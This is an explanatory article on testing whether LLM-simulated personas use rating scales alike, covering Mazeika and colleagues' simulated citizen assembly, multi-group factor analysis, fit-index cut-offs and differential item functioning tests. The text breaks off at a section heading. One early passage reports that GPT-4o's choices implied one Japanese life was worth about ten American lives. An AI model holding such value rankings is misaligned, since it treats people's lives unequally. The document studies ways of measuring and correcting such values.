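# Measurement invariance tests for intensity ratings from simulated personas

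## What does it mean to ask whether simulated citizens use a rating scale alike?

In psychometrics, the statistics of psychological tests and questionnaires, measurement invariance means that a question works the same way for every group of people who answer it, so researchers can compare the groups' answers. This condition has recently begun to matter for language models, which can answer survey questions in the role of a particular person. The researcher starts the prompt with a short description of the person, such as "a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio, married, Republican", and then asks the question. The description is called a persona prompt, and a model together with one persona prompt is a simulated citizen.

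Suppose the nurse and a student in Oregon, both simulated, rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they want a national carbon tax, and both answer 8. The sum of their ratings, 16, is meaningful only if both eights stand for the same strength of wanting. But the model might give the nurse an 8 only for policies she would march for, and give the student an 8 for any policy she mildly likes. This could happen even though one model writes both ratings, because different persona prompts may change how the model uses the scale as well as what each citizen wants.

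An intensity rating is a number or an ordered category that a respondent uses to report how strongly they want or oppose an outcome, meaning a policy or a state of the world. Ordinary polls contain many of them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reproduces a poll question about how high a priority the US federal government should give to more spending on education. The answers are coded 1 to 4, from "a top priority", which 53.8% of the human respondents picked, to "should not be done", which 3.9% picked. Anyone who averages those codes treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and treats each step as the same size for every respondent.

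One reason to add up such numbers is to build a target utility, a single ranking or score over outcomes that combines many citizens' numbers, and then train a model to match it. One well-documented attempt to train a model on simulated citizens used votes.

### The simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that large language models' choices between outcomes fit a utility function fairly well, and that some of the utilities were ugly. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. To correct such values, they overwrote a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizen assembly, modeled on bodies of people selected by lot to settle a contentious question. The simulated assembly voted without the discussion that real assemblies hold first.

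The procedure starts from 373 outcomes, each a short text, with examples ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a national carbon tax. From the roughly 69,000 possible pairs, the researchers sampled 12,746 questions asking "which of these two would you prefer?". For each question, they drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile gave age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They then assigned each profile a party, Democrat or Republican with equal chance, so the assembly has no independents and a citizen's party is unrelated to the rest of the profile.

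Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, played every citizen. Each citizen cast one vote on the pair, and the share of the six votes that went to an outcome became the training target:

p(o₁ preferred to o₂) = votes for o₁ / 6

With six voters, the share of citizens who voted for A can take only seven values. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of the questions to move its probability of answering "A" towards that share. A further term in the training objective kept the model's internal activations on ordinary instruction data close to their original values. On the 2,550 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% before training to 90.6% after. Mazeika and colleagues also report that political bias was visibly lower on their map of models and politicians. In open-ended questions, the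 model chose its own highest-utility outcome slightly less often after training, 30.0% of the time compared with 36.6% before.

The 90.6% measures how well a small model copies the majority vote of six simulated citizens, with a 4–2 vote counting as much as a 6–0 vote. It doesn't measure whether the six resemble six Americans. The citizens also can't express how much the choice matters to them. A vote for the carbon tax over the kayak counts the same whether the citizen would give up a year's salary for the tax or barely cares.

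Mazeika and colleagues do call the vote shares fine-grained targets, on the ground that relative frequencies capture nuances in the assembly's utilities. They capture how widely the citizens agree, which is a different thing from how much they care, and the method then converts the one into the other. To read off a model's utilities, the researchers use a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome x has a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and

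P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more often a model chooses x over y, the larger the estimated gap. Suppose the fine-tuned model reproduces a 5–1 vote perfectly. On that pair alone, its estimated gap is about 0.97 times the square root in the formula, and it is 0.97 whether the five voters were passionate or nearly indifferent. Breadth of support goes in and something that looks like strength of preference comes out.

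### Why someone would want intensities

Take six citizens and two outcomes, A and B. Four of the citizens mildly prefer A. The other two strongly prefer B.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 6 | 5 | A |
| Each of the two | 2 | 7 | B |
| All six together | 28 | 34 | A wins 4–2 |

A count of votes selects A and a sum of ratings selects B. Many people think the sum is right, at least when the two stand to lose something serious and the four would hardly notice. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is general. Unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility, two populations can produce identical shares in every pairwise comparison and still differ in total welfare. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between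 two options looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. No aggregation method can recover the difference, because the data do not contain it.

There are other solutions besides ratings. Halpern and colleagues point to results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of voter types. They also point to work that infers intensity from how long a person takes to choose. Asking for a number is the most direct method, and with a simulated citizen it takes one more line of prompt.

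Adding up the ratings, however, assumes that the citizens use the scale alike. In the table, B wins by 6 points because of the two citizens whose ratings lie five points apart. Suppose their persona prompts lead the model to spread its answers out, so that an amount of wanting that moves the other four citizens' ratings by one point moves theirs by three. Each five-point gap is then worth 5/3 of a point on the majority's scale. The two gaps add up to about 3.3 points, against the majority's 4, so A should have won. The result changes whenever the stretch exceeds a factor of 2.5. The vote count isn't affected, because stretching a citizen's scale never changes which of two outcomes she rates higher.

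Counting votes has the drawback of giving everyone equal weight regardless of what is at stake for them, but it is a rule about political equality and requires no measurement. Summing ratings requires at least what economists call unit comparability, where gains and losses can be compared between persons, and some uses of the ratings require full comparability, where levels can be compared too. Theorists often stipulate comparability. For example, Halpern and colleagues place everybody's utility between 0 and 1 when they bound the welfare that training on comparisons can lose. Printing a scale from 0 to 10 does not make personas' ratings comparable, because the endpoints do not determine what a persona's 10 stands for.

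### Has anyone added up such ratings since?

None of the later studies closest to the assembly both asks census-style personas for ratings and sums them into a training target. Most use votes. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) has model agents represent the communities of a city, evaluate packages of transit fares, sales taxes and driver fees, and vote on them under three collective decision rules. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 Korean personas to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. They left scales out of their main survey because earlier work had found that models' answers shift with labels, option order and the framing of the scale. The personas still represented people poorly. Their answers differed from the human survey by 29 percentage points on average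 across demographic groups, and on six of the eight questions at least one group was close to unanimous where people were far more divided.

Other systems do produce a number for each person but then discard its size. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a procedure in which a personalized reward model predicts how much each participant will like each candidate statement. The procedure then turns each participant's scores into a ranking and picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that uses only rankings. Converting the scores to rankings removes both the intensities and any differences in scale use.

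The system in *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) comes closest to real use of graded ratings. It selects a short slate of statements to represent a group in proportion to its opinions. GPT-4o reads each participant's writing and predicts their utility for a statement on a scale that might run from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". The algorithm starts at the top level and looks for a statement that enough participants support at that level or above. If it finds none, it moves down a level. It applies the same threshold to everyone, so each level has to mean the same thing for every participant. The evaluation then averages ratings across people. On one set of birth-control drug reviews, with ratings from 1 to 6, the system's slate scores 3.42 and the weakest baseline scores 2.58.

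The participants here are real people whom the model imitates from their own texts (80 patients in each set of drug reviews, 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky), so they are not simulated citizens in the census sense, but the same problem applies. Boehmer and colleagues prove that their guarantee of proportionality weakens gradually when each predicted utility lies within some fixed error of the true one. That error could cover small personal differences in scale use, but the theorem assumes that the true utilities share a scale. A more basic worry is that when the evaluation used a separate rating procedure, again with GPT-4o, to estimate the same preferences, its outputs correlated only weakly with those of the original procedure. If the number given to one person depends that much on the method of asking, comparisons between people have a weak basis. *The Complexity of Justified Representation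 with Additive Utilities* (2026) mentions earlier work of this kind as one way to estimate voters' numerical utilities and acknowledges that exact ones are hard to elicit.

Instead of using ratings, one could infer each persona's utilities from many pairwise choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted this way to seven recent models without a persona predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. But utilities fitted separately to different personas have no common unit. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits a separate utility function to each of six personas, among them a mathematician and a slacker, and to the plain assistant. Multiplying one persona's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the fit unchanged. The study therefore standardizes the values within each persona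 before comparing them. The standardized values can show which topics each persona likes best, but not whether one persona likes a topic more strongly than another does. A rating scale appears to supply the missing unit, because every persona is given the same endpoints, 0 and 10.

### What a citizen wants and how the answer expresses it

A rating depends on how strongly the respondent wants the outcome and on how the respondent converts that strength into a number, and both can differ between respondents. The strength, called the latent intensity, is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes but that the answers are supposed to reflect. If the student answers 8 and the nurse answers 5, the student may want the carbon tax more, or she may just use high numbers more readily. One rating from each of them is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

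Persona prompts can easily mix what a citizen wants with how the citizen expresses it. The prompt that Mazeika and colleagues used asks the model to draw on the profile's biases and beliefs, which concern what the citizen wants, and to match its accent, tone and choice of words, which concern expression. It also tells the model not to assume far-left views for a Democrat and, for a Republican, "do not assume moderate ideologies". Tone can have little effect on a forced choice between A and B. But if the same prompt were followed by a scale from 0 to 10, the line about Republicans could well push their ratings towards the ends. The ratings would look the same whether the simulated Republicans had come to want things more strongly or the model was treating vehemence as the right manner for the part.

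In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith gave the condition that rules out the second explanation, and *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) restates it for tests on language models. An item (one rating question) is invariant if respondents with the same latent intensity, meaning how strongly they want the outcome, have the same distribution of answers in every group. Psychometricians also use weaker versions (configural, metric and scalar invariance) that require only part of this.

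Invariance allows groups to want different things. If simulated Democrats average 8 on the carbon tax and simulated Republicans 3, invariance can still hold, provided the gap comes entirely from what they want. Equal averages do not establish invariance, since a group with weaker desires and a habit of giving high numbers can have the same mean as a group with stronger desires and no such habit. Invariance also depends on which groups are compared. Sühr and colleagues consider humans and language models, and argue that a questionnaire validated on people need not measure the same trait in a model. Adding up the ratings of simulated citizens requires invariance between groups of personas, which a questionnaire could have even if it lacks invariance between humans and models.

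Meredith's definition is awkward to apply because it compares respondents with equal latent intensity, which a researcher cannot observe directly. She has to estimate it from the simulated citizens' answers, which requires several items that reflect the same underlying preference.

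## How does multi-group factor analysis test for measurement invariance?

Suppose a researcher asks each simulated citizen three questions about the carbon tax, all answered from 0 to 10: how strongly they want it, how disappointed they would be if Congress rejected it, and how much they would give up to get it. If all three answers depend on how much the citizen wants the tax, they should rise and fall together. Factor analysis uses the correlations among the answers to estimate an unobserved quantity. The multi-group version fits the same model to several groups at once, here simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans, to test whether the answers depend on that quantity in the same way in each group.

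The model places every answer near a straight line:

x = τ_ig + λ_ig·η + ε

Here x is a citizen's answer to item i, g is the citizen's group, and η is the latent intensity, or how much the citizen wants the tax. The loading λ_ig is how many points the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ_ig is the expected answer when η is zero. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the answer. It averages zero, and its variance, θ_ig, can differ between items and groups. The equation is an ordinary regression with an unobserved predictor, η.

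The parameters can still be estimated, because the model has consequences for things a researcher does observe. Write α_g and ψ_g for the mean and variance of η in group g, and assume that the residuals of different items are unrelated. Then

mean of item i = τ_ig + λ_ig·α_g

variance of item i = λ_ig²·ψ_g + θ_ig

covariance of items i and j = λ_ig·λ_jg·ψ_g

Software searches for the parameter values that bring these means, variances and covariances closest to those in the data. Invariance concerns only the parameters that relate the answers to η (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007, *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*). The mean and variance of η can differ between groups.

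### Choosing an origin and a unit for the latent intensity

The data don't determine the scale of η, the latent intensity, just as choices don't determine the unit of utilities fitted separately to each persona. If we halve everyone's η and double all the loadings, the model predicts exactly the same answers. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 1 to everyone's η and subtracting each item's loading from its intercept leaves the predictions unchanged.

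The researcher therefore has to choose a scale, and there are two common ways to do it. She can set the loading of one item, called the marker item, to 1 and its intercept to 0, which expresses η in that item's points. Or she can set the mean of η to 0 and its variance to 1 in one group, which makes the unit one standard deviation of wanting in that group.

In a model with no equality constraints, the researcher has to fix the factor's scale separately for each group, so a value of 1 among the Democrats can't be compared with a value of 1 among the Republicans. Constraining the loadings to be equal gives both groups the same unit, and constraining the intercepts to be equal gives them the same origin. With both constraints, she can fix the scale among the Democrats only and estimate the Republicans' mean and variance on that scale.

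Setting a marker item's loading to 1 in both groups assumes that the item relates to the factor equally strongly in both. If it doesn't, the difference shows up in the other items' loadings instead.

### The four levels

Researchers usually fit four models in order, each setting more parameters equal across groups than the one before. The example below shows what each model adds. The simulated Democrats have loadings of 2, 1.5 and 1 on the three items, intercepts of 5, 5 and 3, and residual variances of 1. The table gives the expected answers of simulated Republicans who want the tax exactly as much as the Democrats do, when one parameter at a time differs from the Democrats' value.

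| What differs for the Republicans | Level that fails | Expected answers at η = 0 | Expected answers at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 5, 5, 3 | 7, 6.5, 4 |
| Item 3 has a loading of 0 | Configural | 5, 5, 3 | 7, 6.5, 3 |
| Item 3 has a loading of 2 | Metric | 5, 5, 3 | 7, 6.5, 5 |
| Item 2 has an intercept of 7 | Scalar | 5, 7, 3 | 7, 8.5, 4 |
| Item 1 has a residual variance of 4 | Strict | 5, 5, 3 | 7, 6.5, 4 |

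**Configural invariance** requires the same items to reflect the same latent variable in both groups, but all the numbers can differ. In the failing row, what a Republican persona would give up for the tax is unrelated to how much it wants the tax, perhaps because the language model bases that answer on the household income in the prompt. The third item then has zero covariance with the other two among the Republicans, compared with 2 and 1.5 among the Democrats. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking at this level that the factor model fits in every group and that the standardized loadings are large enough, for example above 0.3 or 0.4.

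Three items are too few to test the model's fit. They give nine numbers per group (three means, three variances and three covariances), and the model has nine free parameters per group, so it reproduces any ordinary set of answers perfectly. Four items give 14 numbers per group for 12 parameters, so the model can fit poorly and its fit can be tested.

**Metric invariance** adds the requirement that loadings be equal across groups. A failure can show up in the covariances between items. Among the Democrats, these are 3 (items 1 and 2), 2 (items 1 and 3) and 1.5 (items 2 and 3). If the loadings were equal, the Republicans' covariances would all be the same multiple of these, because only the variance of η could differ. If the Republicans instead have a loading of 2 on item 3, and the same variance of η, their covariances are 3, 4 and 3, which are 1, 2 and 2 times the Democrats'. No single change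 in variance can produce that pattern, so the test can detect the failure. The test depends only on the ratios between loadings, so it would miss a persona prompt that stretched all three items by the same factor. A later section covers this problem.

**Scalar invariance** also requires the intercepts to be equal across groups. Suppose the Republican personas want the tax one unit less on average. With equal intercepts, their mean ratings should be lower by 2, 1.5 and 1 points, in proportion to the loadings. But if the model makes Republican personas sound more disappointed about everything, item 2 has an intercept of 7 for them, and their mean on that item is half a point higher than the Democrats'. A single difference in how much the groups want the tax can't explain gaps of 2, −0.5 and 1. The sums of the three ratings would then differ by 2.5 points between the groups, instead of the 4.5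 points due to the difference in wanting.

Researchers long neglected the intercepts. Wu and colleagues cite a 2000 review of invariance studies, 99% of which tested loadings and only 12% of which tested intercepts.

**Strict invariance** also requires equal residual variances. In the last row of the table, both groups have the same expected answers, but the Republicans' answers to item 1 vary more. At η = 1, about two thirds of Democrats answer between 6 and 8, and about two thirds of Republicans between 5 and 9. If the residuals are normally distributed, strict invariance is equivalent to Meredith's definition, because both groups then have the same distribution of answers at each η, not just the same average.

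### Comparing the models

Each added constraint makes the fit a little worse, or at best leaves it unchanged, because the software has fewer parameters to adjust. Whether the fit has become worse by more than chance would produce is a statistical question, and the traditional answer is the chi-square difference test. The chi-square of a model is its misfit multiplied by the sample size less one:

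χ² = (N − 1)·F

F measures the distance between the means and covariances in the data and those the model implies, and is zero if they match exactly. A model's degrees of freedom are the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. If the added constraints are true, the increase in χ² from one model to the next follows a chi-square distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the constraints added.

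*Development and validation of the perceived university employment support scale* (2025) reports figures for every step of a comparison between men and women among 560 students. The configural model has a χ² of 576.5 with 328 degrees of freedom, and the metric model has a χ² of 583.9 with 344. Constraining the loadings to be equal therefore raises χ² by 7.4 for 16 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce an increase above 26.3 only one time in twenty, so an increase of 7.4 gives no sign that the loadings differ. The scalar and strict steps raise χ² by 9.2 and 10.0, also far below their thresholds.

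This test is sensitive to sample size because it multiplies F by N − 1. Suppose constraining the loadings to be equal raises F by 0.01. With 501 respondents, χ² rises by 5, which is not significant for two constraints. With 5,001 respondents, it rises by 50, and the test rejects equality even though the loadings differ by the same amount. Cost limits N in a survey of people, but a researcher can generate as many simulated citizens as she likes, and so can make nearly any small difference statistically significant.

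Wu and colleagues show that the choice of criterion can change the result in samples of ordinary size. They compared eighth-graders' scores on an international mathematics test in all 21 pairs of seven countries, with 945 to 1,887 pupils per pair. The chi-square difference test rejected equal loadings in 19 pairs, while a rule based on the CFI, an index of fit, rejected them in two.

At the scalar step, all the remaining pairs of an English-speaking and an East Asian country also failed by the CFI rule, which Wu and colleagues read as widespread bias in the mathematics test. Another possible cause is that the step also forced the two countries in each pair to have the same mean ability. It set five intercepts equal and added five degrees of freedom, but it would have added only four if the second country's mean had been left free, as it should be. With the means held equal, a real difference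 in skill would count as a failure of invariance. The same constraint on simulated Democrats and Republicans would produce "biased" intercepts on every subject where the parties disagree.

### Fit indices and their cut-offs

Most researchers now judge the steps by two indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares a model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated to one another, and gives the share of the baseline's excess misfit that the model removes:

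CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

A CFI of 1 means no misfit beyond what chance would produce, and 0.95 means that 5% of the baseline's excess misfit remains. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the excess misfit per degree of freedom, corrected for sample size. With G groups,

RMSEA = √( G·(χ² − df) / (df·(N − 1)) )

and lower is better. For the configural model of the employment support scale this gives 0.052.

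The usual rule accepts a step if the CFI falls by no more than .010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than .015. Both numbers come from simulations, in which researchers generate data with known differences between groups and measure how much the indices change. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) tested 20 indices with two groups and recommended the change in CFI, along with two others, because it did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Chen (2007) ran two sets of simulations, with differences in loadings, intercepts and residual variances, and proposed cut-offs for each level.

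These limits are rules of thumb. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that lacked invariance and found that a CFI limit of .002, five times as strict as the usual one, seemed to work well. Fan and Sivo point out that such indices were designed for covariances, so it is unclear how they behave in a test of means, such as the scalar step. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* (2025) applies the usual limits but acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best indices or limits. The choice seems to affect what researchers report. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed psychological studies and found that researchers who reported such indices tended to claim higher levels of invariance.

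The CFI's formula gives another reason for caution, because a drop of .010 means extra misfit equal to 1% of the baseline's excess misfit. If a constraint adds 15 points of excess misfit, the CFI falls by .015 when the baseline's excess is 1,000, which fails, but by only .005 when it is 3,000, which passes. The baseline's excess is larger when the items correlate more strongly or the sample is larger. In a larger sample, though, the constraint's own misfit would usually grow too, which is why the index is fairly insensitive to sample size. Neither cut-off measures the error in a sum of ratings, so a set of items can pass with a drop of .009 and still be off by enough to reverse a close decision between two policies.

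### Why the configural model has to fit first

The later steps measure change from the configural model, so poor fit in that model can go unnoticed. *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the mental health continuum-short form (MHC-SF)* tested a questionnaire on Dutch adolescents and counted fit as acceptable if the RMSEA was below .08 and the CFI was above .90. Across genders, the configural model missed the first criterion, with an RMSEA of .083, and narrowly met the second, with a CFI of .919. The CFI then fell by .000, .006 and .004 over the next three steps, and the study concluded that the questionnaire had full strict invariance.

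The RMSEA improved from .083 to .079 as constraints were added, although χ² rose at every step. The RMSEA averages misfit over the degrees of freedom, and each constraint increases their number. If the new constraints add less misfit per degree of freedom than the original model had, the RMSEA falls even though the original misfit remains.

Small changes in fit mean little when the starting model is wrong. Suppose the three carbon-tax items reflect both wanting the tax and a general willingness to make sacrifices, but the researcher fits a single η. That η blends the two, so even if its loadings were equal for Democrats and Republicans, she would not know whether a higher score meant that a persona wanted the tax more. According to Wu and colleagues, further testing is not appropriate if configural invariance fails.

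Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have been far too lenient here, because factor analysts traditionally disregard tests of whether a model fits at all. For example, the employment support scale's configural χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom by about 248, which would almost never happen by chance. Yet its CFI of .973 counts as good, so most researchers would go on to the metric step. Hayduk's position is the stronger one when the items are new, as questions written for personas usually are, because there is not yet any independent reason to think that they reflect one thing.

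### Ratings with a few ordered categories

The straight-line model suits answers that vary continuously. Answers on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" do not, since a respondent can only pick a category and no line describes the choice well near the ends. Psychometricians therefore put an unobserved continuous response x* between the latent intensity and the answer:

x* = λ_ig·η + ε

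The respondent picks a category according to where x* falls among a set of thresholds κ. The answer is 1 if x* is below κ₁, 2 if it is between κ₁ and κ₂, and so on, so five categories require four thresholds. The thresholds replace the intercepts, which researchers usually set to zero in this model. Scalar invariance then means that loadings and thresholds are equal across groups.

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, give an example of unequal thresholds for an item scored 0, 1 or 2. The upper threshold is 1.5 in one group and 1 in the other. Respondents with the same underlying response of 1.25 therefore answer 1 in the first group and 2 in the second.

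The estimation method also has to change, because the standard one, maximum likelihood for normally distributed answers, treats the codes 1 to 5 as measurements on a continuous scale. The usual replacement is a form of weighted least squares (DWLS or WLSMV in the software), which first estimates the correlations between the unobserved responses and then fits the factor model to those correlations. Researchers often treat a rating from 0 to 10 as continuous because it has eleven categories, but that would be a poor approximation for personas if the language model only ever answers 2, 7 or 8.

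Changing the estimator also changes the fit indices. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) reports a CFI of .92 for its five-factor model in the main analysis and .98 with DWLS on the same data. That difference is six times the .010 change in CFI that is supposed to distinguish invariance from non-invariance. Researchers should at least use the same estimator throughout, and they can't assume that cut-offs developed for one estimator apply to another.

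Researchers also don't agree on the order of the steps. *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory (MHI-5)* (2025) tests thresholds before loadings. *AI literacy for self-regulated learning among pre-service teachers* (2026) tests loadings first, with a warning that this order comes from its software and is not universal. When responses have only two categories, as in a yes-or-no vote, researchers test loadings and thresholds together because they can't distinguish the metric model from the configural one.

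### Does comparing raw averages require strict invariance?

Factor analysis estimates each group's mean latent intensity, correcting for any differences in loadings and intercepts that the model allows. People who build a target utility would more likely sum the raw ratings instead. Psychometricians disagree about how much invariance summing ratings requires.

Many think scalar invariance is enough for comparing means. In the straight-line model the residual averages zero, so a larger residual variance makes the answers noisier without changing their mean. Leitgöb and colleagues take this view of latent means, and note that most applied studies don't test strict invariance, since it has no direct consequences for such comparisons.

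Wu and colleagues argue that strict invariance is necessary because the residuals may contain more than noise. If they are pure noise, a difference in their variance between groups is only a difference in reliability. But if the residuals of several items are correlated, something other than η is affecting the answers, and it may differ between groups. With personas, it could be a habit of using the top of the scale. This worry is reasonable, but testing residual variances addresses it only indirectly, because a habit that raised all answers by the same amount would leave the variances unchanged.

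For ordered categories, Tse and colleagues show that comparing raw averages requires strict invariance even when the loadings and thresholds are equal, contrary to common practice. Suppose a five-point item has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and two personas have the same latent intensity, which puts the centre of x* at 1. The expected answer is 3.93 for a persona with a residual variance of 1 and 3.67 for a persona with a residual variance of 4. The larger variance lowers the average because the scale stops at 5, which limits high answers more than low ones. For a persona in the middle of the scale, the effects in the two directions cancel out.

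In simulations with 2,500 data sets per condition, Tse and colleagues gave two groups the same mean latent intensity but made the residual variance of three of the ten items 2.25 times as large in one group. A standard t-test on the raw averages should have found a spurious difference 5% of the time, but the rate reached 18.6% with five response categories and 19.5% with seven. The rate rose with group size because a larger sample detects the shift in the raw averages more reliably but does not remove it. Generating more personas would therefore make false alarms more frequent.

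The same work supports part of the common practice. For items with three or more categories, researchers can compare latent means under scalar invariance if the means come from a correctly specified model. For two-category items, comparing latent means requires strict invariance, just as comparing raw averages does. So the two camps differ partly because one is discussing latent means and the other raw averages. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025), which applies the four levels to respondents played by a language model, follows the stricter rule for raw averages.

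Someone who adds up five-point ratings from simulated citizens should therefore test for strict invariance, or compare latent means instead of raw ratings. When a test fails because of one or two items, partial and approximate invariance methods can allow for them, but these methods correct the latent means and not the raw sum. For ratings from 0 to 10, scalar invariance is about enough as long as the ratings stay near the middle, where the straight-line model holds. If personas answer 9 or 10 to everything they favour, their ratings bunch at the top of the scale, and unequal scatter biases their averages in the same way as on a five-point scale.

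## How does differential item functioning single out one faulty question?

A test of equal loadings or thresholds covers all the questions together, so a failure doesn't identify which ones caused it. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) check each question separately. A question has DIF if respondents with the same latent intensity but from different groups tend to answer it differently.

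As with invariance in general, the groups may still want different things. Psychometricians call this real difference "impact", and Wallin and Huang (2026) strictly separate it from DIF in *Differential Item Functioning*.

### The graded response model

Many DIF tests for rating scales use the graded response model, which gives the probability that a respondent answers in category k or higher:

P(Y ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

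Here Y is the answer and θ is the latent intensity. (The factor model used η for the latent intensity and θ for residual variances.) The threshold b_k is the latent intensity at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering k or higher. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises as θ increases.

For example, a survey might ask personas "How strongly do you want a national carbon tax?", with answers "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "strongly" and "very strongly". The threshold for "strongly" is how much a persona has to want the tax before it is more likely than not to answer "strongly" or higher. When the question's discrimination parameter, *a*, is high, a small difference in how much personas want the tax usually changes the answer, and when it is low, the answer depends mostly on other things.

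Suppose a is 1.5 in both parties, but the threshold for "strongly" is 0.5 for simulated Democrats and 1.2 for simulated Republicans. Among personas with θ = 1, about 68% of the Democrats answer "strongly" or higher, compared with 43% of the Republicans. These two groups want the tax equally, but taken at face value, their answers suggest that the Republicans want it less.

This is the threshold model for ordered categories from the previous section, with a logistic distribution for the residual. The discrimination a is the loading divided by the spread of the residual, and b_k is the threshold from that model divided by the loading. Noisier answers in one group therefore lower its a, so comparing discriminations can also detect unequal residual variances.

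Thresholds are hard to estimate when personas avoid a category. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had an open-weight OpenAI model answer questions about digital skills as 1,300 Korean personas. On the seven questions about personal computers, the personas chose the lowest of four categories in 16 of 9,100 answers, while people chose it 21.5% of the time. A related threshold model failed to converge on these answers. It converged on seven questions about mobile devices, but its estimate of the lowest threshold was −14.7, compared with −2.25 for people. A group difference in such a threshold would mean very little. The usual remedy is to merge rare categories with their neighbours, but merging "strongly" and "very strongly" would discard the distinction an intensity rating is supposed to record.

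### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The table gives the probability of answering "strongly" or higher for Democrats and for two versions of the Republicans. The first version has a higher threshold, as above. The second has the Democrats' threshold but half their discrimination.

| Latent intensity θ | Democrats (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) | Republicans, higher threshold (a = 1.5, b = 1.2) | Republicans, lower discrimination (a = 0.75, b = 0.5) |
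|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | .10 | .04 | .25 |
| 0.5 | .50 | .26 | .50 |
| 2 | .90 | .77 | .75 |

A higher threshold makes Republicans less likely to answer "strongly" at every level of wanting. The gap in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is 1.05 throughout. Psychometricians call a constant gap like this uniform DIF. Uniform DIF corresponds to unequal intercepts or thresholds in factor analysis, so it violates scalar invariance.

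If the question has a lower discrimination for Republicans, the direction of the gap depends on θ. Republicans who hardly want the tax answer "strongly" more often than equally unenthusiastic Democrats, while Republicans who want it a lot answer "strongly" less often than equally keen Democrats. This is non-uniform DIF, which corresponds to unequal loadings and so to a failure of metric invariance. The two curves may cross outside the range where the respondents lie. If all the personas had θ above 0.5, Republicans would always be less likely than Democrats with the same θ to answer "strongly", but the size of the gap would vary.

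### Testing with ordinal logistic regression

Regression tests for DIF go back to Swaminathan and Rogers in 1990. The researcher first needs a number for how much each persona wants the tax, called the matching score. The simplest choice is the persona's total over all the items. She then fits three regressions to the answers on one item:

1. logit P(Y ≥ k) = α_k + β₁·score
2. logit P(Y ≥ k) = α_k + β₁·score + β₂·group
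3. logit P(Y ≥ k) = α_k + β₁·score + β₂·group + β₃·score·group

If the second regression fits clearly better than the first, party helps predict the answer even among personas with the same score, which indicates uniform DIF. If the third fits clearly better than the second, the effect of party depends on the score, which indicates non-uniform DIF. For each comparison, she doubles the difference in log-likelihood. With two groups and no DIF, the result follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 one time in twenty. She then repeats the procedure for every other item.

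*The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale* applied the procedure to Spanish and American respondents. For the sixth item, adding nationality raised the chi-square by 49.3, and adding the interaction raised it by only another 0.5. The item therefore has strong uniform DIF and no sign of non-uniform DIF.

According to Wallin and Huang, matching respondents on total scores removes the influence of real group differences if all items discriminate equally well, but not in general. Large differences in what the groups want can then look like DIF in an item that has none. This is a serious problem for simulated partisans, whose views differ widely. Matching also requires personas from both parties at similar scores. If nearly all Democrats score above 8 and nearly all Republicans below 3, the regression has almost no comparable pairs and has to extrapolate.

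Choi, Gibbons and Crane (2011) present *lordif*, software that matches people on an estimate of θ from the graded response model instead of on their total scores. They applied it to 29 anxiety questions answered by 766 people, comparing those under 65 with those 65 and over. It flagged five questions, and matching on total scores flagged the same five and one more, "I felt upset".

One of the five, "I felt fearful", shows why the researcher should run both tests. Adding age group alone hardly improved the prediction (p = .42), but adding the interaction improved it significantly (p = .004). The item's discrimination was 3.04 for the older group and 1.95 for the younger. A single test of both terms together would have given p = .011 and missed the item at the study's threshold of .01.

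### The likelihood-ratio test

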